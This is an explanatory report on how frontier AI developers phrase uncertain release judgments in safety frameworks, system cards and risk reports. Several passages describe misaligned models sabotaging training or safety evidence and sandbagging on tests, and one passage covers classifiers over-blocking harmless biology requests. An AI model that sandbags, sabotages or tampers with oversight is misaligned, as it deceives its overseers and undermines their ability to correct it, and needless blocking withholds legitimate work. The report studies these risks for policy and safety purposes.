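# How frontier AI developers communicate uncertainty when they decide to release a model

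## What does a developer decide when it releases a model, and where does it say so?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new one, a developer must judge whether the model could cause a catastrophe by itself or help someone cause one, and, if so, whether the company's safeguards are good enough. It publishes its answer in a system card (some developers call it a model card), a report released with the model that describes its tests, safeguards and risks. The evidence often leaves some doubt, and developers increasingly acknowledge this in what they publish.

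A developer sets out its rules for release decisions in a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.

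OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the simplest layout. It tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

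Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks. Google's list of dangers is longer than OpenAI's, adding nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend).

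Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

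### One release, in order

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a developer may release a different checkpoint from the one it tested. Google compares later versions with the last one it fully assessed. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

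The company then tests the model against its thresholds. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Where it wants more evidence, it adds slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, so OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at the highest settings, with the best available software for letting the model use tools. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research.

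The finding can change while the company is still preparing the release. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

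Outside testing comes next or runs at the same time. A third-party evaluator is a private or governmental organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety argument. Its access window is the time it has with the model before release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and when such testing is "available and feasible". In November 2026 OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting to host assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

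If the model is or may be over a threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an industry report, sorts these into limits on what the model can do, training in how it behaves, systems that detect and interrupt misuse, and control over who gets access. Safeguards can add substantially to the computing a model requires. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer can also release a model to only some users. Google announced on 30 September that it would for now open Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a restricted set of users, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

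Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. At OpenAI, this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and may decide without it, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. They need approval from both only when their case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

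Google's rules on risk assessment are less specific about who decides. They let an "appropriate governance function" accept the remaining risk of a small early release, such as one to trusted testers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's governance section thin and its external accountability limited. The other two companies are clearer about who decides, but at both, the decision is not independent of the business because the person who runs the business also accepts the risk.

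The system card comes last. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked area and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where it considers them necessary to protect safety or intellectual property. The card is therefore OpenAI's own account of its decision. Its wording matters a lot, down to each hedge (a word or phrase that lowers the confidence of a claim) and verbal probability (a likelihood in words, such as "very unlikely", rather than numbers).

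### Use inside the company comes first

A developer's staff have often been using a model before the public gets it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes three stages: research, when the company keeps a model inside sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, when it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely; and external deployment. A model can do damage even if only its developer uses it, for example by writing the company's code. Anthropic is particularly worried about systems widely used within AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

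The frameworks differ in how they treat internal use. Google must assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Its requirement that safeguards reduce misuse risk to an acceptable level does not apply to internal use, and the matching requirement for models that could automate AI research covers internal use only when Google regards that use as high-risk. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and safeguards during development for any model rated Critical. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has analysed publicly.

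OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that the decision should come even earlier. It wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### Three documents, two kinds of claim

A system card covers one model at release, while a safety framework applies to every model the company makes. Anthropic has added a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and the riskiest of those that only its staff use. In it, Anthropic argues for its assessment of how large the catastrophic risk from these models is, and must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

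Readers often can't tell what kind of document they have from its title. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a single model, so it serves as a system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It exists alongside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described at the time as the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

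In any of these documents, a developer can base its statement that a model is safe enough on either of two claims. The first, a rule-out judgment, is that the model has not reached a capability threshold. Google accepts such a model for release because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The second is that the model has, or may have, the dangerous capability, but the safeguards are adequate. Google calls the risk without safeguards inherent risk and the risk that remains with safeguards in place residual risk. OpenAI has its staff write one internal report on whether the model has reached a threshold and another on whether the safeguards are adequate.

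A rule-out judgment and a claim about safeguards need different evidence. A rule-out judgment is wrong if the testers missed an ability, and there may then be no special safeguard to catch the mistake. A claim about safeguards is wrong if attackers find a way round them, however good the capability tests were. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. It can no longer make that argument for cybersecurity, because Astra is at the Critical threshold, so the case for release there depends entirely on the safeguards. The standard those safeguards must meet is vague. OpenAI's advisory group has to be "confident" that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

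### What the frameworks require when the evidence is unclear

OpenAI's rules account for uncertainty more fully than other developers' rules do. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. It starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Applying a threshold's safeguards without having determined that the model has crossed it is known as precautionary activation. OpenAI gives this as an example of past caution but does not commit to doing it every time.

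Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to warn it before a model reaches one. It can move the thresholds if progress speeds up. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The main text of Anthropic's policy has no general rule for a model that may or may not be over a threshold, but some of the thresholds themselves allow for uncertainty. The misalignment threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a system in wide use could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, even if Anthropic has not shown that the model can do this. Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety, and it admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. None of the three companies attaches a probability to words like "plausible",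 "confident" or "acceptable" in its rules on assessing risk.

### Five things a developer can be unsure of

"We are uncertain" can refer to quite different gaps in knowledge. The most familiar is about what the model can do. For example, testers may fail to get a model to break into a well-defended network even though it has the ability, and it may succeed six months later when someone gives it better tools.

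A release decision can depend on how a model tends to behave, not only on what it can do. A coding model may be able to hide a flaw in the software it writes, but a test of that ability cannot show whether it would ever do so unasked. Google will accept a model at its lower, "tracked" level for misalignment if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

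Developers are also uncertain whether their safeguards will hold. A filter may block every request for weapons advice that a developer's testers devised, then fail after release against a phrasing nobody had tried. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to meet its own standard but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

A developer can also consider the wrong dangers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, whereas Google counts large-scale manipulation among its severe risks. If Google is right, OpenAI could report every test under that framework accurately and still overlook a serious threat. OpenAI does list manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it calls its approach exploratory. A developer may also suspect a danger but be unable to examine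 it fully. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

The last doubt is whether the tests measure what they should. A model that answers every question in a written quiz on laboratory technique may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work at a bench. If most new models get nearly everything right, the quiz is saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate safe from dangerous levels of ability. Low scores can mislead too, because a model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's remedy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Google gives the question its own section in the chemical and biological chapter of the Gemini 4 Argon report. This doubt also applies to the judgments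 about ability and behaviour, which rest largely on test results, and running the same tests again does not reduce it.

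## How do developers word a judgment they are unsure of?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, though it did not know whether the model needed them. The safeguards came from AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of a series of levels in the company's safety framework at the time. Some make it harder to get dangerous help from the model, and others make it harder to steal its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" but "could not rule out the need" for it.

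A model crosses the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use one. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below this threshold to release under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. It decided in advance to give its next top model the ASL-3 safeguards, even if it was still unclear whether the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it expected to need some practice with them.

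Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Anthropic had also asked outside experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, a practice called red-teaming, and some reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These results removed the margin that had justified lighter safeguards for 3.7 Sonnet, though they did not show that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4. Anthropic added that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

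Because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic didn't have to hold Opus 4 back until it knew whether the model was above the threshold. If the model was below it, the unneeded safeguards would use some extra computing, a "moderate" amount in Anthropic's early tests, and annoy users whose harmless requests the filters caught. If the model was above it, the protections were already running. Anthropic kept the right to go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the stronger safeguards weren't needed.

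Anthropic's policy let it release a model under ASL-3 only after determining that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up, and Anthropic stated that finding without a hedge. Precautionary activation therefore still requires the developer to rule out a level of ability, but a more dangerous one, which is easier to rule out because the model is further from it.

It also shifts much of the remaining doubt onto the safeguards, which had to meet the standard of making Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that nobody could confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe by this route, so the company read the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, such as one that also covers unlikely paths, but rejected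 them partly because their burdens would be out of proportion to their benefits.

The main obstacle was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what goes into and comes out of Opus 4 and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic had tested an earlier version in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. That is decent evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about Opus 4, because the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. At launch they also covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Anthropic also assumed that a novice would need a model's guidance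 for weeks or months. It left shorter use out of its main analysis, while admitting that it had no confident view of how likely that danger was.

### "Treating" a model as High

OpenAI adopted a similar practice the same year but worded it differently. It applied its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and then to GPT-5 in August 2025. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability". It had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice the kind of help that defines High.

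By using the word "treat", OpenAI states which safeguards it will apply but not whether it thinks the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been more informative about Opus 4, since it stated both what it would do and that it had not reached a finding.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna together in July 2026, it again wrote that it was "treating" all three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In the next sentence, it wrote that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. The second statement is easier to get wrong because it is a claim about the models themselves, which a test could show to be false.

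By 2026, OpenAI's phrase "treating as High" probably reflected much less doubt than it had a year earlier. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures that PhD scientists have written from their own work, with details changed so that the answers are not online. OpenAI uses a score of 36.4%, the level of an 80th-percentile expert, as a sign of High capability. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported a score of 48.4% for Astra, or 63.5% after adjusting for questions the model refused, and said it might retire the test because models were close to saturating it. A reader who sees "treating as High" in a 2026 card can't tell from the phrase alone whether the model was a close call, as OpenAI suggested GPT-5 was, or was far above the threshold.

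### From "cannot rule out" to "meets" in four weeks

Astra's cybersecurity rating is unusual because OpenAI published its doubt while it was still unsure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its wording grew firmer over the next few weeks. In the overview of the system card, published on 3 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". In the detailed section on cybersecurity, it was slightly less firm, writing "we believe that Astra meets" the threshold.

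A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks of every severity on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's most direct evidence came from two trials in which its experts supervised Astra but could not give it hints. In the first, Astra spent 29 hours building a working attack on a widely used web browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra started with limited access to a hardened operating system and took control of it within 12 hours.

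Those results are striking, but whether two targets count as "many" is a matter of judgment. Some evidence also pointed the other way. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra could exploit new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main set. OpenAI could have defended "cannot rule out" given this evidence, but it chose the firmer wording.

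That choice is understandable. If OpenAI is wrong that Astra meets the threshold, it has spent money on protections it did not strictly need, but wrongly declaring Astra below the threshold would have left those protections missing when an attacker came. A developer can therefore reasonably sound sure when it announces that a model is dangerous, at least if it has the safeguards in place, but it should need much better evidence to confidently rule out the danger.

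### "With some uncertainty"

Anthropic qualified its wording when it ruled out a possibility in its system card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser limits, and only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it.

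The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The weapon need not be new. This threshold is close to the one at issue with Opus 4. CB-2 covers new weapons. The main barrier to developing one is currently a shortage of the right experts, so a model has CB-2 capability if it can help a well-funded team complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

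In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capability and falls short of CB-2, and adds: "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". Later sections express less confidence about CB-1 and more about CB-2. On CB-1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did, and, after the relevant tests, that this model "may cross" it. On CB-2, it writes: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross" the threshold. Someone who reads only the summary would therefore think Anthropic is more certain about CB-1 than the later sections suggest, and perhaps less certain about CB-2.

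Uncertainty about CB-1 hardly matters, because the safeguards are on either way. The CB-2 judgment matters more, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Anthropic's evidence for this judgment includes a test in which experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic says no expert has yet given any model a 4. The reviewers also found many faults. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures for doses and yields, and kept returning to the same design however they asked. Until somebody challenged it, it assured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem. Catching such mistakes takes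 expertise that a CB-2 model would have to replace.

Results were less reassuring on a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, in which the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above that group's 75th percentile, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction half of the task beat the best human score. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the best people in the field on short tasks of this kind. It calls such skill necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

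A planning exercise was more directly relevant to CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organisers concluded that, in this scenario, generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This is evidence that the model can replace some expertise, and ruling out CB-2 depends on the model being unable to replace the scarcest kind. The exercise doesn't refute the CB-2 judgment, however, because someone with a PhD in plant pathology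 is far less expert than the few world-leading specialists, and the specialists in the exercise noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed.

Anthropic says it is less confident because the red-teamers generally worked with an earlier checkpoint, which it suspects was somewhat clumsier than the released model. It had removed the safeguards from this checkpoint so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, so it says the problem reduces its confidence only "modestly". But it ruled CB-2 out because of the model's weaknesses, which it may have overestimated by testing a clumsier version.

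### What the doubt changed

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5 in June. These restrict "dual-use" biology, meaning research that is useful in medicine but could also help someone make weapons, and they go further than the safeguards on weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did not declare either Mythos model to be CB-2, so this is a partial form of precautionary activation, in which a model officially below the threshold gets more protection than its status requires. The hedge in September helped justify keeping these safeguards but added nothing new to them.

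Doubt does not always lead to stronger safeguards. In the same card, Anthropic reported on a test of whether the model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's second tier of concern. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because models appear to have saturated the test and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but Opus 4 had also produced worrying scores on imperfect tests, and Anthropic concluded then that it must act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic draws no such conclusion about manipulation in the 2026 card's summary. "Inconclusive" and "cannot rule out" can describe the same evidence, but a developer that writes "cannot rule out" is usually obliged to act.

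### What score would have changed the verdict?

In November 2026 Anthropic released the next version, Fable and Mythos 5.2, and again found the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews each major system card, quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had teams work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

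Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but criticised Anthropic for deciding whether the numbers, which rise with each model, were high enough without having told readers what number would count. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would give warning when someone works out how to get round the models' remaining weaknesses. The first objection also applies to the 5.1 card. Anthropic set benchmarks there, and the model beat several of them, but beating them was never going to be enough for a CB-2 finding, so readers can't tell what result would have been enough.

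OpenAI has partly answered this objection for its own Critical threshold in biology, which covers experts pursuing new pathogens. It publishes an "indicative threshold" for each test, and Astra scored below all of them. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on predicting how single mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. Its best score on ranking which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. It was also well below the threshold on forecasting how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve over 30 days.

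For each of these three new tests, OpenAI wrote that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult." It chose the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, calls the approach preliminary and expects to change it. The uncertainty is now in the threshold rather than the verdict, which is an improvement because outsiders can at least dispute a number.

How a company describes a result can depend on where it sets its threshold, as a test that Anthropic and OpenAI both run in similar form shows. The model has to predict which altered versions of a virus's shell will assemble properly, using data that Dyno Therapeutics supplied to both companies on a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA. Anthropic counts a result as notable if the model does better than a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins, and Mythos 5.1 did.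 OpenAI sets its threshold at a correlation of 0.600, compared with 0.288 for the simple use of ESM-2, and Astra got 0.528. The scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI gives its model thousands of worked examples and Anthropic gives none. Even so, Astra would easily have passed a threshold like Anthropic's, while OpenAI reported it as below the threshold.

### The wordings side by side

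The table sets out the judgments by their exact hedges.

| Judgment | Verdict | Hedge | Reason given | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 | None reached | "could not rule out the need" | Clearly better results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Release under ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI: GPT-5, biology, August 2025 | Treated as High | "decided to treat" | Caution, without definitive evidence | Safeguards for High |
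| OpenAI: GPT-5.6, biology and cybersecurity, July 2026 | Treated as High | "are treating" | In cybersecurity, "a meaningful step up" | Safeguards adapted to each model |
| OpenAI: Astra, cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | None reached | "cannot rule out" | Early test results and expert assessments | Pause on internal work that lacked the new controls |
| OpenAI: Astra, cybersecurity, 3 September 2026 | Critical | "we believe" | Attacks on hardened software without human help | Release with stronger safeguards and monitoring |
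| OpenAI: Astra, tests for Critical biology, September 2026 | Below every threshold | Thresholds "difficult" to set | Scores on four current tests | Safeguards for High; preparation for Critical |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1, CB-1, September 2026 | Treated as crossed | "difficult to say with full confidence" | More capable than models already treated this way | Classifiers, access controls and protection against theft |
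| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1, CB-2, September 2026 | Not crossed | "with some uncertainty" | Weak ideas, poor judgment, errors only experts catch | Expanded biology safeguards without a CB-2 label |

None of these hedges comes with a probability. "Some uncertainty" might mean a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong, and those would call for different decisions. The companies' ratings of overall risk, such as "low", have the same problem. A company's actions are often a better guide to how worried it was than its wording. OpenAI stopped work inside the company when it used "cannot rule out" in August, whereas Anthropic left its biology safeguards unchanged when it wrote "with some uncertainty" in its September card.

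Google is terser, marking a capability threshold as "not reached" in its cards for Gemini 4. That wording doesn't show that Google was surer of its verdict than Anthropic was about CB-2, and a reader can't tell from it whether the model fell far short of the threshold or just short. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish more material to examine for hedges. Of the 28 cards in Free Systems' *Model Cards* index, 16 are from those two companies and six are from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI together. Counting admitted doubts would be a poor way to compare the companies' safety, because it would make the two that publish most look the least safe.

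### When the next safeguards are missing or too expensive

Treating Opus 4 as if it had crossed a threshold worked because the next level of safeguards existed and Anthropic had the resources to use them, but neither condition always holds.

Biology safeguards hinder people with good reasons to ask about viruses and poisons. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were catching too much harmless work. Anthropic still blocked requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the original blocks had protected nobody. In cybersecurity, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses, because the company wants a wider safety margin while it improves the filters.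 Vetting reduces the burden on scientists who can prove who they are and get access to Mythos, but it does less for an unvetted student or small laboratory.

In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the safeguards. Such precautions restrict some users, but they also let a developer release a model whose risks it can't rule out. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to prefer "we cannot rule it out, so we added safeguards" to a long delay while it finds the answer.

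Once a developer has applied safeguards as a precaution, it has less reason to find out whether the model needs them. In 2025 Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. By September 2026 it was treating its new models as CB-1 because they were more capable than older models it had treated the same way. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means a provisional judgment can become permanent without anyone determining whether the model crossed the threshold.

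Safety then depends on the safeguards, which can have gaps. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested OpenAI's latest model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and also runs separate classifiers around them. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had been making up for the gap in the model's training. If OpenAI had been relying on the model's own refusals, the label "High" would have implied protection that the early version lacked.

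The decision is harder when a developer can't rule out that its model has reached a threshold and hasn't finished building the safeguards for it. OpenAI was partly in that position on 7 August. It didn't yet have stricter controls for some of its internal work with Astra, so it paused that work until the controls were in place. It encrypted copies of the model, isolated its test environments and set up monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. The delay was short, perhaps because a large software company knows how to build these safeguards.

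Ambiguous results may be harder to handle in biology. In September OpenAI said it was "beginning to prepare" for models at the Critical level. It had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, which helped it expand its list of safeguards to consider. A company can't switch on safeguards that it is still considering, so if the next model's results were ambiguous, it would have to withhold the model, restrict it to a few users, or argue that the safeguards for the High level were enough.

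OpenAI has not had to make that choice so far, because GPT-6.2 Astra missed most of the thresholds for Critical biology by a wide margin, though it came fairly close on the virus-shell test. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological ability. But OpenAI finds these thresholds difficult to set and expects to revise them, and a "cannot rule out" judgment would now have far more serious consequences than it did for GPT-5. Anthropic would face much the same problem if it could not rule out CB-2 for a model and the expanded safeguards it already uses proved too weak. Its old promise to pause in such a case has not bound it since February 2026.

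## What do "very low" and "low" risk mean?

Anthropic judges whether each new model has crossed a threshold, and it also rates the catastrophic risk from all its models together, usually in a word or two. One of these ratings covers the risk that a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025 and "low" in August 2026.

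### Ten months of ratings

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, "very low", to the sabotage risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. The report was practice for ones that the company's safety framework might later require. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low" meant that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "do not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. "Significant" is no easier to turn into a number than "very low".

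In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in both a sabotage report on the model and the company's first *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do.

In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic quantified the size of the harm but not its probability. The harm was sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Anthropic judged harm on this scale "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed all of it closely. It judged such harm "highly plausible" if models did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between, because Anthropic's staff used it widely,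 sometimes with no human operator, but it was not fully reliable.

In April, Anthropic kept the label for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, but described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk could therefore rise without changing the label, and readers could not tell how much further it could rise before the label changed. In the version of 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the version of 10 April, it claimed only a path to "significant improvement", and only for the failures it had already found in Mythos Preview. The rating stayed the same in both versions, although Anthropic had become less confident about the future.

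Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned how much the company's alignment tests of the model had contributed to the April conclusion. It thought those tests were not yet critical, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone looked at the results. If that is right, "very low" mostly reflected the models' limited capabilities, and the case for it weakens as models become more capable.

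The two labels are easy to confuse. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the alignment risk "low" in the system card's summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, it intentionally raised the rating to "low".

### Raising a rating because of doubt

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which staff used heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

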